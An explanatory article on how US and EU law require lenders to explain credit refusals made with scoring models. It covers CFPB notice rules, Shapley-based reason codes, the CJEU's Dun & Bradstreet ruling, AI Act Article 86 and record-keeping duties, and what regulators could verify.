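Applicants who are refused credit in the United States or the European Union have a legal right to some explanation. The EU will also require the companies that build and use credit-scoring systems to keep records of design, testing and operation. A lender can name the main reasons for a refusal only if it has a sound way to extract them from its model, but it can keep honest records of its tests without explaining any output.

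### Reasons in a US refusal notice

When a US lender refuses credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it to send an adverse action notice. The notice must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Shanklin and colleagues trace the duty to 1976 amendments. Lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and they wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short and to correct errors. A false reason that sounds harmless would defeat both purposes.

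The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, requires in its *Comment for 1002.9* that a lender's reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't omit a principal reason just because its link to repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may just list "length of residence". The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

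Such a notice implies a ranking of the model's inputs, but it doesn't show the applicant how much longer she should have lived at her address, or whether that alone would have been enough. The CFPB lets lenders produce the ranking in different ways. One accepted method compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Another uses the average among all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different rankings.

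| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Credit history | 10 | 25 | 28 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, the applicant is 10 points short on income and 15 short on credit history, so credit history ranks first as a reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points short on income and 18 short on credit history, so income ranks first. If each notice gave only one reason, two lenders using the same scorecard could lawfully give her different reasons.

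Both methods suit a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. A neural network that combines factors assigns no such points. The CFPB also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results, but a network may have no factor scores to compare those results with.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders owe applicants accurate reasons, however complex the algorithm. It also cautioned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders who relied on the checklist of reasons in the official sample forms.

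The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 documents withdrawn that day and argues that consumers' lawyers can still use them in court. Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation. In April 2026 a new rule removed the regulation's "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, but kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Lenders therefore still have to give accurate reasons, but the regulator has withdrawn its explicit warning about approximations.

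### How a bank would turn scores into reasons

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, propose a procedure for identifying the reasons an applicant was refused credit. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for it. The bank uses a model to estimate each applicant's probability of default, p, and refuses anyone above a threshold. It picks a reference profile that would be approved, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), between the applicant and the reference among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons. Because the reference is one profile instead of a whole population, the bank only has to run the model on mixtures of two profiles, at most 1,024 of them for ten factors.

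Nair and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, using a neural network and a refusal threshold of 25%. Their reference profile has a default risk of 1.6%, and one refused applicant has a risk of 29.4%. The procedure divides the difference in log-odds, about 3.24, as follows.

| Factor | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 | 59.4% |
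| Number of credit inquiries | 1.173 | 36.2% |
| Balances | 0.126 | 3.9% |
| Use of credit limits | 0.018 | 0.5% |
| Overdue accounts | 0 | 0% |

The notice would list the age of her credit history and the number of inquiries, meaning requests by lenders to see her record.

### Which choices the law supports

The bank has to choose the reference. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law favours one close to the standard for approval, because a notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving, and because applicants need to know how they fell short. One of the CFPB's two example methods supports this argument by using such a reference, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the examples don't make it a requirement.

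Nair and colleagues allow any reference, but the one in their demonstration is far from the approval threshold. The applicant's log-odds are −0.876 and the threshold, a 25% risk, is −1.099, so she missed approval by 0.22. Her log-odds differ from the reference's by about 15 times that amount, and the procedure divides this larger difference among the features. Her three inquiries in the past year account for 1.010 of it. The model's average response to inquiries was close to linear, so one fewer inquiry would probably have lowered her log-odds by about 0.34, enough for approval. A notice that listed the age of her credit history first would direct her attention to something she can change only by waiting.

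The bank also has to decide how to group related measures. Another applicant in the demonstration, with a default risk of 85.8%, had several overdue accounts. When the ten factors are kept separate, the two largest contributions are the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue (1.850) and the total amount overdue (1.712), ahead of the age of her credit history (1.565). A notice with two reasons would therefore list overdue debt twice. After grouping, overdue debt contributes 4.476 and credit history 1.785, so the notice lists both.

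Nair and colleagues group measures partly because switching closely correlated ones separately can create unrealistic applicants. But a group may be too broad to serve as a specific reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group of measures about revolving credit, such as credit cards. A large contribution from the group doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. A lender also generally can't get a group's Shapley value by adding up its members' values.

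The law is least clear about factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and inquiries add 2.5 on their own.

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction from fixing this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit limits | 2 | 4 |
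| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, although fixing either of the other problems would help more. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's use of her limits incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Ranking by the last column would also fail if either problem were enough to trigger the whole penalty of 4, because fixing one alone would achieve nothing and the notice would mention neither.

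Shanklin and colleagues find that the law doesn't settle how to treat a joint effect when choosing which factors to list. Dividing the effect between factors avoids counting it twice, but lenders don't have to report how much each factor contributed, so it is unclear why that division should determine which factors appear. In this example, a notice with four reasons would avoid the problem by listing every factor, but it couldn't do so for a model with twenty.

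A bank also could not cite a good faithfulness score as independent evidence that its reasons are the right ones. Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking notices by the bank's procedure is equivalent to ranking them by a version of faithfulness correlation, so the notice the procedure chooses always gets the best possible score on that measure.

### The EU right to "meaningful information"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

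Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain sociodemographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, which didn't fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough, but the company sent nothing more. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, another court appointed an expert, who thought she should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

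The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated decision-making works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, even if the process is complex. The court held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

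For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Anyone with the model can test this kind of counterfactual, but the court did not specify which changes to report. Its purpose also differed from that of the US notice, because it wanted people to be able to contest a decision. If CK would have got the contract with a different date of birth, knowing this would not help her in her next application, but it might help her challenge the refusal.

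The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible but false account. If the Austrian court finds that the real profile differed from the one sent to CK, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. Yet the CJEU did not require the company to give her everything on the expert's list, so she may have to trust the explanation. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever granting it would reveal a trade secret.

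The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but these can include a score from a company that only supplies scores. In 2023 the CJEU treated a credit score as such a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The European Commission has since proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case wrote *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* in summer 2026.

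### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation for decisions that rely on "high-risk" systems, which include systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system, to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

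Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when an employee makes the final decision with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so the GDPR still governs a fully automated refusal.

Article 86 may require less knowledge of the model. Suppose a lender replies that its system rated the applicant a high risk, that an employee reviewed the rating, and that the main elements were her income and a recent default. The reply describes the procedure but does not show that the rating depended on her income. Courts will have to decide whether "main elements" includes the reasons for the system's output. If it does, the lender faces the same problems as a US bank, but without the CFPB's examples of acceptable methods.

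### Documentation and logs

The AI Act's record-keeping duties concern the system as a whole. They fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed.

| Provision | What it requires | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation, written before the system goes on the market and kept up to date | Ten years after that date (Article 18) |
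| Article 12 | A system that can log events automatically | Six months for logs under the provider's control, unless other law sets a different period (Article 19) |

Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks can keep both kinds of record in the files that financial law already requires.

Annex IV covers much of what model cards and datasheets contain. The provider must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and their assumptions, what the system optimises, and where the training data came from. It must also include signed and dated test reports, the system's known limitations, and its accuracy for the groups it is meant for. Finally, it must assess the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs. This is the closest Annex IV comes to requiring explanations of single outputs, and it doesn't prescribe a test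 of whether the interpretations are correct.

The logs may still contain too little information to check an explanation. Article 12 requires systems to log events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, but it lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't expressly require a credit system to record the exact input or the random draws. Article 18 doesn't list a working copy of the model among the things to keep. Ten years after a system's launch, a regulator might be able to read all its test reports but be unable to rerun a credit refusal.

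### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

These record duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A week before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from the National Law Review, lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses.

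The starting date for Article 86 still seems to be August 2, 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that date remained in place for provisions the Omnibus had not postponed. The postponement concerns the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act, which contains the articles on documentation and logs. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, with the provisions on enforcement and remedies.

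A lender could still dispute this. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems are in Chapter III, so a lender might argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. A lender could also cite the Act's grace period, which in its original wording exempts systems already in use from the whole regulation unless their design changes significantly. Until a court rules on these points, it is safest for a lender to assume that applicants already have the right to ask for an explanation. If so, they got that right at least 16 months before the AI Act requires lenders to keep the logs that could help check the explanation.

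### Financial supervisors

Bank supervisors, unlike applicants, are concerned with whether a faulty model could cause large losses. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong examined this in *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements. They observe that existing rules on model risk seldom mention explainability but often imply it, since a bank can hardly validate or review a model that none of its staff understand.

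They consider methods such as SHAP and LIME useful but warn that the results can be inaccurate or unstable. They suggest that supervisors could accept models that such methods can't explain well in return for better performance, if the bank assesses the risks properly and has adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest restricting complex AI to certain kinds of exposure or setting an output floor. For example, if the standard formula requires €100 million and the floor is 72.5%, the bank must hold at least €72.5 million, however low its model's estimate.

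A capital floor is a sensible safeguard for depositors because it limits the damage directly, even if every explanation of the model is wrong. It does not help an applicant whom the bank refused by mistake, since a mistaken refusal rarely threatens the bank's capital. A supervisor's decision to accept a less explainable model because it performs well therefore does not settle what the bank owes the applicant.

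### What a regulator could verify

Suppose a regulator has the records, the applicant's data and a working copy of the model. Each duty allows different checks.

| Duty | What the regulator could check | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| US notice | Whether the model used the listed factors, and whether the lender's method ranks them highest | Whether a different reference or grouping would be more suitable |
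| GDPR explanation | Whether the stated change in the data really changes the result | Whether the company left out a more important change |
| Article 86 | Whether an employee reviewed the case, and how often employees overrule the system | Why the system gave its rating |
| Technical documentation | Whether the reported tests give the same results again | Whether the system was right about one applicant |
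| Logs | Which version ran, when, and what happened next | Why that version gave that output |

For a US notice, the regulator could also replace the listed factors with the reference values and run the model again. But a second refusal wouldn't prove the reasons false, because other problems may each have been enough for a refusal. The CFPB also doesn't require that fixing the listed factors would have led to approval. The regulator can confirm that the bank followed its procedure more easily than it can show that the procedure identifies the right reasons.

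Without the model, the regulator can do little more than check that a notice exists, that the listed factors appear in the documentation, and that the log shows the right version. US lenders must keep applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months, but to repeat the bank's calculation the regulator would also need the model, the reference profile and the grouping of factors.
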